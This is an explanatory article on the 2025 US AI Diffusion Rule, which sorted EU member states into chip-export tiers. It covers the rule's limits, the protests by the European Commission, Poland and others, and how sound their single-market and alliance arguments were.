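# The EU and Polish protest against the country tiers in the US AI Diffusion Rule

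## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and how did it divide the EU?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation of January 2025 that put conditions on the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued it as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" a week before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups and split the European Union between the first two. Ten member states could go on buying chips almost freely, while the other seventeen, including Poland, faced limits. The European Commission, the Polish government and others protested. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

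### Chips and export controls before 2025

Advanced AI chips are data-centre processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers use them to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's numerical parameters (its "weights") using vast quantities of data, and then to run the trained models for users. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, connected in a cluster and running for months. Chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 as part of its Hopper family. Newer chips outperform it, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

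European buyers had few AI chip suppliers outside the reach of US law. Mizuho Securities estimated that Nvidia held between 70 and 95 per cent of the AI chip market (Euronews, 2025). US controls also cover chips made abroad if their production relies on certain US technology or software.

The United States began restricting exports of these chips in October 2022, arguing that foreign armed forces and intelligence services could use them for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. At first the controls required a licence mainly for sales to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to more countries. US export regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and the 2023 controls covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the last of which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. Countries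 that also belonged to either of two groups of closer partners were exempt.

Until 2025, an ordinary company or university in any of the seventeen states could order as many H100s as it could afford without a US licence, just as a German one could, because the earlier licence requirement did not cover any EU member state.

There was an exception based on ownership. From November 2023, a buyer anywhere in the world needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese cloud company could not avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Lisbon. This headquarters test considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent are based as well as where the chips go. In its original form, covering Macau and the embargoed countries, the test remained in force after enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule ended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS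 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test still applied.

### Aims and dates

The earlier controls were based on the judgement that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the wrong country. The AI Diffusion Rule kept those controls and also responded to a concern about large numbers of chips in all other countries. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Bureau of Industry and Security officials argued that every export of advanced models, or of the means to produce them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer has been vetted and is in an allied country with strong export controls. Diversion means that chips, or access to them, pass to someone who isn't allowed to have them. As evidence of it, the officials cited published reports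 that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls.

The rule also aimed to spread American technology. The administration wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials conceded that the benefits of AI would not be fully realized unless trustworthy foreign companies could buy chips in large quantities, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the infrastructure for training the most advanced models would stay in the United States and closely allied countries,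 while American AI spread around the world. Under that plan, most countries would use frontier AI that companies had developed in a few others.

BIS replaced the old list of controlled destinations with a worldwide licence requirement and added several licence exceptions, which let exporters who meet set conditions export without applying. The rule also brought the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time, but left published weights uncontrolled.

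The administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, and the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, published it on 15 January. It was an "interim final rule", which lets an agency put a regulation into effect before taking comments. The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, which was also the deadline for comments. Some security requirements for data centres were delayed further, to January 2026. This timetable left the next president to decide whether to enforce the rule.

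### The three tiers

Lawyers, journalists and officials in the capitals concerned soon began calling the three groups of countries "tiers". The legal list of favoured countries is in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the US export regulations.

Tier 1 consisted of the countries on that list: the United States itself and 18 partners. Eight of the partners lay outside the EU, namely Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Tier 3 took in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for which BIS went on presuming that it would refuse a licence. Tier 2 was everyone else, some 120 countries according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from Israel and Singapore to Brazil. The EU's 27 members divided as follows:

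- Tier 1 (ten states): Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.
- Tier 2 (seventeen states): Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria and Slovenia in central Europe; the three Baltic states, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania; Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Greece in the south-east; and Portugal, Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus.

The division closely followed when countries had joined the EU. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) pointed out in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, written for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, that all thirteen states that joined in 2004 or later were in Tier 2. Of the fourteen older members, only Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal were also in Tier 2. BIS named two general criteria for the favoured list, safeguards against diversion and a suitable AI "ecosystem", but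 the rule did not explain how any particular country had met or missed them.

The White House said Tier 1 countries faced no restrictions, which was nearly right. A buyer there could receive chips without a licence, but it first had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass them to a company based outside Tier 1 without US permission. The promise covered resales from Germany to Poland as well as to Brazil. The rule also applied a new and much wider headquarters test. To buy chips without a licence, a company had to be located in a Tier 1 country, and it and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in Tier 1 countries. A data centre in Frankfurt did not qualify if it belonged to a company in Warsaw.

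### What a Tier 2 buyer could still get

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, and not in numbers of chips. TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the multiplication puts different modes of working on one scale. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* gives the fastest version of the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. (A second figure, twice as high, depends on a shortcut for data with many zeros, and the TPP formula leaves it out.) One H100 therefore has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, more than three times the 4,800 at which any chip came under the worldwide requirement. Dividing the rule's limits by that number turns them into chips:

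| Limit | TPP | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,899 |
| Country allocation after doubling | 1.58 billion | 99,798 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 39,982 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,859 |

The results are so close to 1,700, 50,000, 100,000, 40,000 and 320,000 that officials probably chose the chip numbers first and converted them afterwards. Four of these figures appear in the White House's summary. The figures apply only to the H100 and chips of equal performance. A country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached its limit with fewer of them.

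Suppose a Polish company wanted 5,000 H100s for a data centre near Warsaw. In 2024 it could simply have ordered them. Under the new rule, the seller would have had to apply to BIS for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would have presumed approval and counted the 5,000 chips towards Poland's country allocation, which was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. Once Poland had used up its allocation, BIS would have denied further applications as a matter of policy.

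Licensed chips began to count against the allocation on 1 January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), months before anyone had to comply with the rest of the rule. Chips that a country already had did not count, and chips that broke down or left the country were subtracted from the total. Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, so Malta, with about half a million people, got as much as Poland, with more than 36 million. Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, a figure that Euronews compared with the cap. That is nearly ten times as many as Poland could have licensed by this route in three years.

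A government could double its country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House wanted a broader agreement, in which the partner would align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with American policy. Countries that made such an agreement were to appear in paragraph (b) of the same supplement no. 5. No country seems ever to have been listed there. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation from late July 2025, has the heading of paragraph (b) and no country beneath it.

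Small orders did not count towards the national allocation. An exception for "low processing performance" let each buyer acquire up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it had not used up its yearly amount. A laboratory in Kraków that needed 200 H100s, for example, would have had to do little more than complete some paperwork. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not multiply its quota through subsidiaries. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research institutes.

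BIS offered large data centres a separate way to obtain chips. Since October 2024, data centre operators had been able to become "validated end users", which BIS vets in advance and which can then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule split this status into two kinds, and chips received under either kind did not count towards the country allocation.

Companies could apply for universal status only if they or their ultimate parent had headquarters in Tier 1, which excluded all Polish-owned companies. One authorisation let them build in any country outside Tier 3. There was no fixed limit on the number of chips, but at least 75 per cent of a company's AI computing power had to stay in Tier 1 countries, no more than 7 per cent could go to any single country outside them, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A French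 or American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's entire allocation.

Companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply for national status, which was valid for one country at a time. Each company had a separate ceiling in each country, which rose every quarter, from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. Several operators could hold the status in one country, so on paper Poland could have had far more than 50,000 chips. BIS set the ceilings about twelve months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

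The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, set heavy conditions for operators. They had to meet a demanding US federal security standard, report their stock of chips twice a year and show that they did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese companies. The text even forbade windows in the core server areas and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response time. Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers. A Polish applicant could not have obtained that status alone, since one passage made it depend on an arrangement between the applicant's government and the United States, although another passage described such assurances only as something that Washington might ask for.

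Even validated operators needed further permission from BIS to train a closed model in a Tier 2 country if it required 10^26 or more computing operations and surpassed the best openly published model. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Perkins Coie, 2025) estimates that this threshold was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day. The restriction therefore spared existing work but affected the next generation of models, which a company could train in Berlin or Madrid but would have needed American consent to train in Warsaw or Vienna.

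## Who protested, and what did they ask for?

The European Commission, the governments of Poland and the three Baltic states, members of the European Parliament and several trade associations objected to the rule between January and early May 2025. Some asked the United States to explain how it had chosen its Tier 1 partners. Polish officials and associations wanted Poland added to Tier 1, while the Commission and the European technology industry wanted the same access for all 27 member states. None of the main protests demanded repeal of the whole rule.

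### The Commission's statement

Two members of the Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded jointly on 13 January, the day of the announcement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden*. Virkkunen was an executive vice-president responsible for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, and Šefčovič was responsible for trade and economic security.

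The three-paragraph *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* first expressed concern about limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". The rule did affect companies as well as countries, since its headquarters test also covered Tier 2 firms building in Tier 1 countries. Virkkunen and Šefčovič then argued that the United States would be richer and safer if the EU could buy advanced AI chips "without limitations". They said, without giving figures or examples, that the two sides already worked closely together, especially on security, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

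The commissioners ended their statement by saying that they had already raised their concerns with the outgoing Biden administration and looked forward to "engaging constructively with the next US administration". They said they were confident of finding a way to keep a secure transatlantic supply chain for AI technology and supercomputers, and they did not threaten countermeasures.

The statement did not mention the single market, which later became the main European argument. Virkkunen raised it three days after the statement in a conversation with Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister. In a written reply to the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament, Standerski (2025) wrote that she told him she had telephoned Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, to express deep concern and to warn that the limits would make it harder to build safe and trustworthy AI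 in Europe. She also said that discrimination between member states was incompatible with the principles of the single market. Her request was more precise than anything in the public statement, as she said the EU expected the United States to treat all member states as Tier 1 countries.

The Commission was particularly worried about its supercomputers. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Science|Business that the measures might affect existing and future machines in several member states (*European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, 2025). Of the nine supercomputers the EU's joint undertaking had commissioned, five were in Tier 2 countries: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. Three more were planned for Greece, Poland and Hungary. Greece and Luxembourg were also due to host two of the EU's first "AI factories", which offer access to supercomputers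 suited to AI. Regnier said the Commission would consult member states and industry over the following weeks and then send its comments to Washington.

### Poland's first reactions

The announcement came at an awkward time for the Polish government. The week before, Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, had told parliament that Poland would become a European leader in building AI factories and would finish its first that year, according to Notes from Poland (2025). He had also announced 4.5 billion zloty for an AI Fund, but the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* pointed out that most of this was EU money that Poland already planned to spend, and not only on AI. In November 2024, the government had announced plans to invest 1 billion zloty (about €235 million) in AI, partly in a Polish large language model.

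On 15 January, Gawkowski wrote on X that the decision was incomprehensible and that the United States should treat all EU countries in the same way, according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Later that day he told reporters that Washington had given Poland no notice, and that the decision was a bad signal because it showed that the administration did not understand "that it has a loyal ally". He asked the foreign minister to take urgent steps and said he would also ask Virkkunen to act. Paweł Wroński, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the ministry had started work on the matter before Gawkowski's appeal.

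The dates confirm what Wroński said. According to Standerski, foreign ministry officials had met US embassy staff on 14 January. The Polish officials said that being in Tier 2 could make Poland less attractive to investors, and that Poland belonged among the closest American allies politically and economically. On 15 January a deputy foreign minister, Jakub Wiśniewski, raised the matter with the American ambassador, Mark Brzezinski. The American side promised further consultations at the technical and political levels. Meanwhile, the Polish embassy in Washington asked the administration why it had put Poland in Tier 2.

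Standerski disclosed the embassy's request on Polish Radio, where he was calmer than his minister. He said the limits would not halt Polish AI development in 2025 or 2026 but were a long-term problem. *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) includes another of his comments in English. He said the tiers were supposed to last until 2027, but a new administration might redraw them completely, so nobody could plan public purchases of computers around them. President Andrzej Duda expected the rule to harm Poland and was dismayed that the United States had put the country in what he called the "second basket", outside the group it trusted most.

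Officials from three Polish ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, on 16 January. They told him that the United States should change its decision in Poland's favour. The Americans suggested that they might review Poland's case but gave no details. The day before, Gawkowski had asked for equal treatment of all EU countries. Moving Poland alone into Tier 1 would have satisfied the officials' request but not his, because sixteen other member states would have stayed in Tier 2.

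### Poland in the Council presidency

In the first half of 2025, Poland also held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate. The country holding the presidency chairs most Council meetings. Polish officials told Center that this made the decision especially sensitive.

Polish officials used the presidency mainly to coordinate and to raise the issue with others. On 21 January the Polish foreign ministry, acting as the presidency, gave a presentation on the rule to a network of EU digital diplomats. Its main conclusions were that the rule sent the wrong political signal about transatlantic cooperation and that member states had to stay united on trade. A week later the Polish government's committee for the presidency adopted talking points expressing concern that treating member states differently undermined the digital single market, broke up the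 EU as a trading bloc and set a dangerous precedent. At hearings of two European Parliament committees on 28 and 29 January, Standerski called the decision arbitrary and without substantive grounds.

The presidency encouraged the Commission and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, to talk to Washington on behalf of the whole Union about how best to lift the restrictions. The presidency did not itself try to negotiate for the EU. The Commission asked the member states for their national positions, which Poland and others submitted on 6 February, and said it would open talks with the new administration.

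Meanwhile, Poland kept up its own contacts. Michał Baranowski, an undersecretary of state in the development ministry, met David De Falco of the US Commerce Department on 22 January, and Polish representatives discussed the rule with American companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos that week.

Members of the Sejm wanted to know whether the government was doing enough. Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska asked what the digital affairs ministry had done to raise Poland's limit from 50,000 chips to 100,000, and what controls Poland had prepared as a guarantee for the Americans. She took the chip limits for yearly figures, but the allocation covered three years. In his reply of 9 March, Standerski noted that countries and companies could apply for higher limits, but he did not mention any Polish application or name any controls. The government apparently preferred to contest its place in Tier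 2 rather than bargain for better terms within it.

Another member, Krzysztof Szczucki, asked whether Poland had been placed in Tier 2 because it had not yet passed a cybersecurity law that would exclude high-risk suppliers. In a reply of 2 March, Standerski (2025) defended the country's record, pointing to a 1.5 billion zloty programme for local government cybersecurity and to incident response teams that worked closely with their counterparts in allied countries, including the United States. He did not say whether the missing law might have contributed to Poland's placement.

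### Researchers and technology associations

Polish researchers and entrepreneurs took the rule as a judgement on their ambitions. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, wrote that the message to Tier 2 countries was to "forget about developing their own superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He noted that the Americans defended the limits by saying they left enough chips for governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. He took this to mean that a country like Poland was supposed to use AI and let others build globally important systems. Jarosław Królewski, founder of the AI company Synerise, said the classification might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". He pointed out that Polish computer scientists often worked for the American companies that led the field.

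Wójtowicz and Zaręba expected no noticeable effect on Poland in the short term, but thought the limits could eventually hinder the government's digital strategy to 2035 and the development of advanced models.

The presidents of the Digital Poland Association, the Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications and the Polish Information Technology Society wrote to the US embassy in Warsaw on 27 January, a week after President Trump took office. In *A letter from the Polish ICT industry* (Polish Information Technology Society), they asked the new administration to reverse its predecessor's decision on Poland and put the country in the first category as soon as possible.

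They based their case mainly on Poland's alliance with the United States. Poland lay on NATO's eastern flank, faced Russian hybrid operations, had sent soldiers to Iraq and Afghanistan, and bought large quantities of American weapons. In the letter, they conceded that the limits did not yet affect any specific AI project, but warned of future harm to research, defence and the training of specialists. They said they understood the ban on exports to China and Russia. They described the rule as a threat to the development of the European Union as well as Poland, but made their request only for Poland.

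Some people in the European AI community addressed their demands to Brussels. Holger Hoos, a German researcher and a founder of the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, told Science|Business that he couldn't imagine a reason for exempting Germany but not Luxembourg. He hoped the shock would make the EU pursue technological sovereignty more aggressively, and he warned that the Trump administration might extend the limits to Germany. He said Europe had one means of pressure, American chipmakers' dependence on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, but he thought using it would be extremely risky and might destroy ASML. Philippe Notton, the head of SiPearl, which designs processors for European supercomputers, however, welcomed the controls. He called them "very good news" for his industry because they might persuade politicians to invest in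 it.

### The Baltic states, Luxembourg and the European Parliament

In their three-sentence *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the ministers regretted that the United States had left several countries off the legal list of favoured countries. They feared "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and harm to their own AI sectors. They offered to work with the Commission and the US administration, but did not say whether they wanted Tier 1 status for their own three countries or for the whole EU.

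In Luxembourg, Laurent Mosar, a parliamentary deputy of the Christian Social People's Party (CSV), submitted a question about the chip limits to the prime minister on 21 January (Mosar 2025, cover letter). Standerski mistakenly listed Luxembourg among the Tier 1 countries in the replies to the Sejm of 2 and 9 March.

In an oral question to the Commission, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) argued that the tiers posed a significant challenge to the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Parliament scheduled a debate on the question for 11 February, with no resolution to vote on. The European Parliament's *EP TODAY, Tuesday, 11 February* listed the debate for about eight in the evening, with Virkkunen to answer for the Commission.

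The trade committee returned to the subject on 19 February. Several members were surprised, and some annoyed, that the Commission still knew so little about the reasons for the American list, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a deputy director-general in the Commission's trade department, told them that it had asked the Americans for their reasons. He reminded the committee that the restrictions would not apply until mid-May, and said that the Commission was trying to negotiate a solution. But the talks were on hold because the US officials concerned were waiting for a decision on AI policy.

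### From the Paris summit to May

Poland had meanwhile raised the chip limits with the new administration. Gawkowski held talks with American representatives at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, mainly about the limits and Poland's plans to support its semiconductor industry, according to the ministry's account in Poland Insight's *Europe announces massive investments in artificial intelligence*. The ministry did not name the Americans in that account, but in March Standerski told Barbara Erling of Reuters that Gawkowski had spoken with Vice President JD Vance about rolling back the curbs on Poland.

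In that interview, Standerski called the Biden administration's decision "irresponsible" and the dialogue with its successor "very constructive". Asked whether Poland might end up in Tier 1, he said that there was "a big chance for that" and that consultations would last until 15 May. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, so his prediction was unconfirmed. He also counted on support from the Commission, although it was asking for access for the whole EU. His ministry was still preparing a formal comment on the rule to submit by the May deadline.

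DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association whose members represent more than 45,000 businesses, submitted its comment on 9 May. It had already protested on 14 January, when it complained that the rule did not treat all EU members and NATO allies equally and called for an EU-US council on critical and dual-use (civilian and military) technology (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025). Its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, presented the proposed council as a possible alternative to the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, with fewer working groups and a sharper focus on defence.

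In its May submission, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) made the most explicit request for equal treatment, urging the United States to recognise the EU as "a single, unified entity" and put all its member states in Tier 1. The association argued that this would reduce regulatory complexity and preserve the digital single market. It also invited the Trump administration to abandon its predecessor's approach. This was closer to a call for repeal than anything the Commission or the Polish government had said, but the association's specific recommendation would have kept the tiers and moved seventeen countries into Tier 1. Switzerland, which the association had listed among the partners that the rule harmed, would have stayed in Tier 2.

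## Were the single-market and security arguments sound?

The single-market argument correctly described how the rule would have worked inside the EU, although the immediate harm was small. The security argument showed that the United States already trusted Poland with sensitive technology, but it did not address American concerns about what happens to chips after they are sold. American officials gave reasons for having tiers but never explained publicly why they put some EU countries in Tier 1 and others in Tier 2.

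### Four cases in the single market

The EU treaties forbid member states from restricting trade with one another, and they let a company from one state set up in another on the same terms as local firms. These obligations do not bind the United States, so the AI Diffusion Rule did not break EU law. The European complaint was that, in practice, companies would have had to treat member states differently within the single market because the US had put them in different tiers. How far this was true depends mainly on section 740.27 of the US export regulations, the licence exception through which Tier 1 buyers were to get their chips.

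The one-time certificate that came with the exception limited resales. According to the text in AGORA, it also required a buyer to get permission from BIS before letting any entity located, headquartered or ultimately owned outside Tier 1 rent computing power to train the closed models that the rule controlled. The seller had to send BIS the certificate of any buyer whose chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

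Under EU law, a German distributor with 500 H100s in stock could simply have shipped them to a customer in Poznań. Under the certificate, it would have needed a US licence. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of approval and counted the 500 chips towards Poland's allocation. The small-order exception would probably not have helped, because it excluded distributors. The seller would have needed permission even if the Polish customer had wanted the chips for an office in Berlin, because the certificate also covered transfers within Germany. A customer in Lyon would only have had to sign its own certificate.

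A German company that wanted its own data centre in Poland was headquartered in a Tier 1 country but would be building in a Tier 2 country. It could have applied for universal validated end user status, which let a company place up to 7 per cent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country. But for a company with fewer than about 24,000 H100s, 7 per cent was less than the 1,700 chips it could have bought in a single year as small orders. The status therefore mainly suited very large cloud companies, and even they had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

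The German company could also have applied for an ordinary licence, but the regulation had two overlapping instructions for such applications. Under one, officials were to presume approval for any company headquartered in Tier 1, with no mention of a cap. Under the other, they were to apply the country allocation to shipments to Tier 2 destinations such as Poland. If the first had prevailed, a German company could have kept getting licences for Polish sites after the allocation had run out for Polish companies. BIS did not have to decide which instruction prevailed, because the rule never reached its enforcement date.

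The reverse case, a Polish company's data centre in Germany, is the best evidence for the European complaint. The chips would have stayed in Germany, and German authorities would have been responsible for stopping any illegal export. Yet the company could not have used the Tier 1 exception. Above the small-order limit, it would normally have had to apply for a licence, while a German competitor would have signed a certificate. It would probably have got the licence, since the rule presumed approval for any user located in Tier 1, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). But it would have faced delay and some uncertainty purely because of where its owners were based, and member states may not impose that kind of unequal treatment on each other's companies.

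The rule restricted cloud services less. A German provider could have rented chips to a Polish developer without permission, either for running models or for training anything below the 10^26 threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reports that no existing model met that threshold. A Polish company that did want to train a controlled model in Germany would have needed permission from BIS. The rule also extended US jurisdiction to controlled weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips, and BIS would by default have refused to let a company based outside Tier 1 receive them. The Polish company might therefore have trained its model in Frankfurt and been unable to bring it home to Warsaw unless it published the weights.

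The Commission and the Baltic ministers were right that the rule divided the single market. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, which had no part in the protest, also described the rule as fracturing the EU's internal market. The divisions were mostly paperwork, caps and the risk of refusal, and they came close to a ban only for the most advanced closed models.

### How large was the harm?

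The Commission's most concrete example was the EU's shared supercomputers. The five already running in Tier 2 countries could have kept using their existing chips but would have had difficulty replacing them. Holger Hoos told Science|Business that an AI factory built in early 2025 would be out of date within three years, and European supercomputers depended entirely on a few American firms for their GPUs. Researchers from across the EU use these machines, so a shortage in Luxembourg would also have affected users in Germany.

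The headquarters test might even have applied to supercomputers in Tier 1 countries. The EU joint undertaking that owns or part-owns the machines has its seat in Luxembourg. On a literal reading, that made it a buyer headquartered in Tier 2, so it would have needed licences for large purchases even in Germany or Finland. BIS might well have found a way round this, but nothing in the rule exempted EU bodies.

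The limit left Poland ample room in the short run. Standerski told Polish Radio that the country would use less than 10 per cent of its limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025). Wójtowicz and Zaręba estimate that Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs, mostly in universities and research centres. The rule would have allowed it to add ten times that number by the end of 2027.

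It would have been an expensive addition. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion. That is about five times the AI investment the Polish government had announced in November 2024. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, that many chips could do 10^26 operations in about two months. The restriction on training advanced models would therefore have constrained a Polish laboratory with access to all of them before the number of chips did.

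The longer-term worry is better founded. CSIS calculated that the allocation would shrink from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s that were to follow. These figures slightly overstate the loss, since the smaller number of chips would provide the same total computing power. But leading developers were building ever larger clusters, so an allocation fixed until 2027 would have amounted to a shrinking share of their computing power. BIS planned to review the limits each year after that, and Polish officials could not know what it would decide. Standerski complained that American decisions were "often detached from established trade rules".

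Companies plan data centres years ahead and can put them almost anywhere in the EU. An investor choosing between Leipzig and Wrocław might have picked Leipzig just to avoid the licences, even if Poland's allocation was almost untouched. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reports that the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* accepted that the caps exceeded near-term demand but thought they could hold back later supercomputers and Bielik, a Polish language model. Bielik is a weak example because the model is small and its developers publish the weights.

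The validated end user scheme could have relieved much of this pressure, but it was easier for foreign companies to use than for Polish ones. CSIS pointed out that big cloud companies from Tier 1 already had most of the required security and monitoring systems, whereas Tier 2 applicants would have had to build them and would have faced closer questions about Chinese equipment. Poland might have ended up with plenty of chips, most of them owned by American companies.

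### Poland's record as an ally

Polish officials argued that a close ally did not belong in Tier 2. Their case was strong if the tiers were meant to rank allies. Fourteen of the 17 EU states in Tier 2 were NATO members. Together with five countries outside the EU, they put 19 of NATO's 32 members in the restricted group. Ireland, which is neutral, was in Tier 1.

Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła, in Small Wars Journal, cited Poland's purchase of 32 American F-35A fighters as proof that the United States trusted the country to protect sensitive technology. In a reply to Sejm member Maciej Małecki on 16 February, Standerski (2025) cited cybersecurity, saying Poland had been a close and credible partner of the United States and other NATO countries in that field for years.

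The best evidence for the Polish case came from the US export regulations, though the Polish side seems to have made little use of it. The regulations had long placed Poland in country group A:5, whose members can receive many controlled goods under a special licence exception. The group contained 25 of the 27 EU states. Cyprus, Malta and Taiwan were in group A:6, which has narrower privileges. Yet the AI Diffusion Rule put Taiwan in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2.

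BIS also still trusted countries in group A:5. In a companion rule that took effect on 16 January, it gave chip designers from Taiwan and from countries in groups A:1 and A:5 a temporary "authorized" status, which allowed them to vouch for the performance of their own chips, as Covington explains. A Polish chip designer could therefore qualify for this status in the same week that the country's data centre operators lost their unrestricted access to chips.

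American officials could have answered that GPUs carry a different risk from fighter jets. Jets go to an air force, under American monitoring, while GPUs go to private companies that may resell them or rent them to strangers over the internet. A loyal government can still fail to notice what a shell company is doing. The alliance argument established that Poland would not knowingly help China, but not how well Poland could stop others from doing so. Polish officials had little chance to defend their enforcement, because nobody told them it was at fault.

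### The American reasons and the line inside the EU

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the official reasons for placing the 18 partners in Tier 1 were their safeguards against diversion and the security and foreign policy interests they shared with the United States.

The concern about diversion was real. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting advanced chips from foreign cloud companies, or using shell companies to build data centres in countries that could still import the chips. Dealing with these risks one country at a time was slow. The United States had spent months negotiating with G42, an Emirati technology company, before G42 gave up its Chinese investments, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft in return for Nvidia chips. The new rule was meant to make such bargains a standard procedure.

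Supporters of the rule liked the leverage this created. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, whose paper is excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, explained that the rule used computing power to shape how AI spread around the world. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* describes the validated end user scheme as a reason for Tier 2 companies to leave the Chinese technology ecosystem. According to CSIS, the caps were also meant to reduce the surplus computing power that might reach China, because the United States could not police every data centre.

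This is a reasonable case for having tiers, and it fits the Gulf states well, but it is much harder to apply to the line between Germany and Poland. The best attempt to do so comes from CSIS, which inferred an unofficial requirement that Tier 1 countries, besides being allies, have re-export controls and enforcement that matched the American ones. Such a difference within the EU is plausible, because national authorities issue and enforce export licences, and some do it better than others. However, CSIS was guessing from the list of countries and cited no cases of diversion through Poland, Portugal or Luxembourg.

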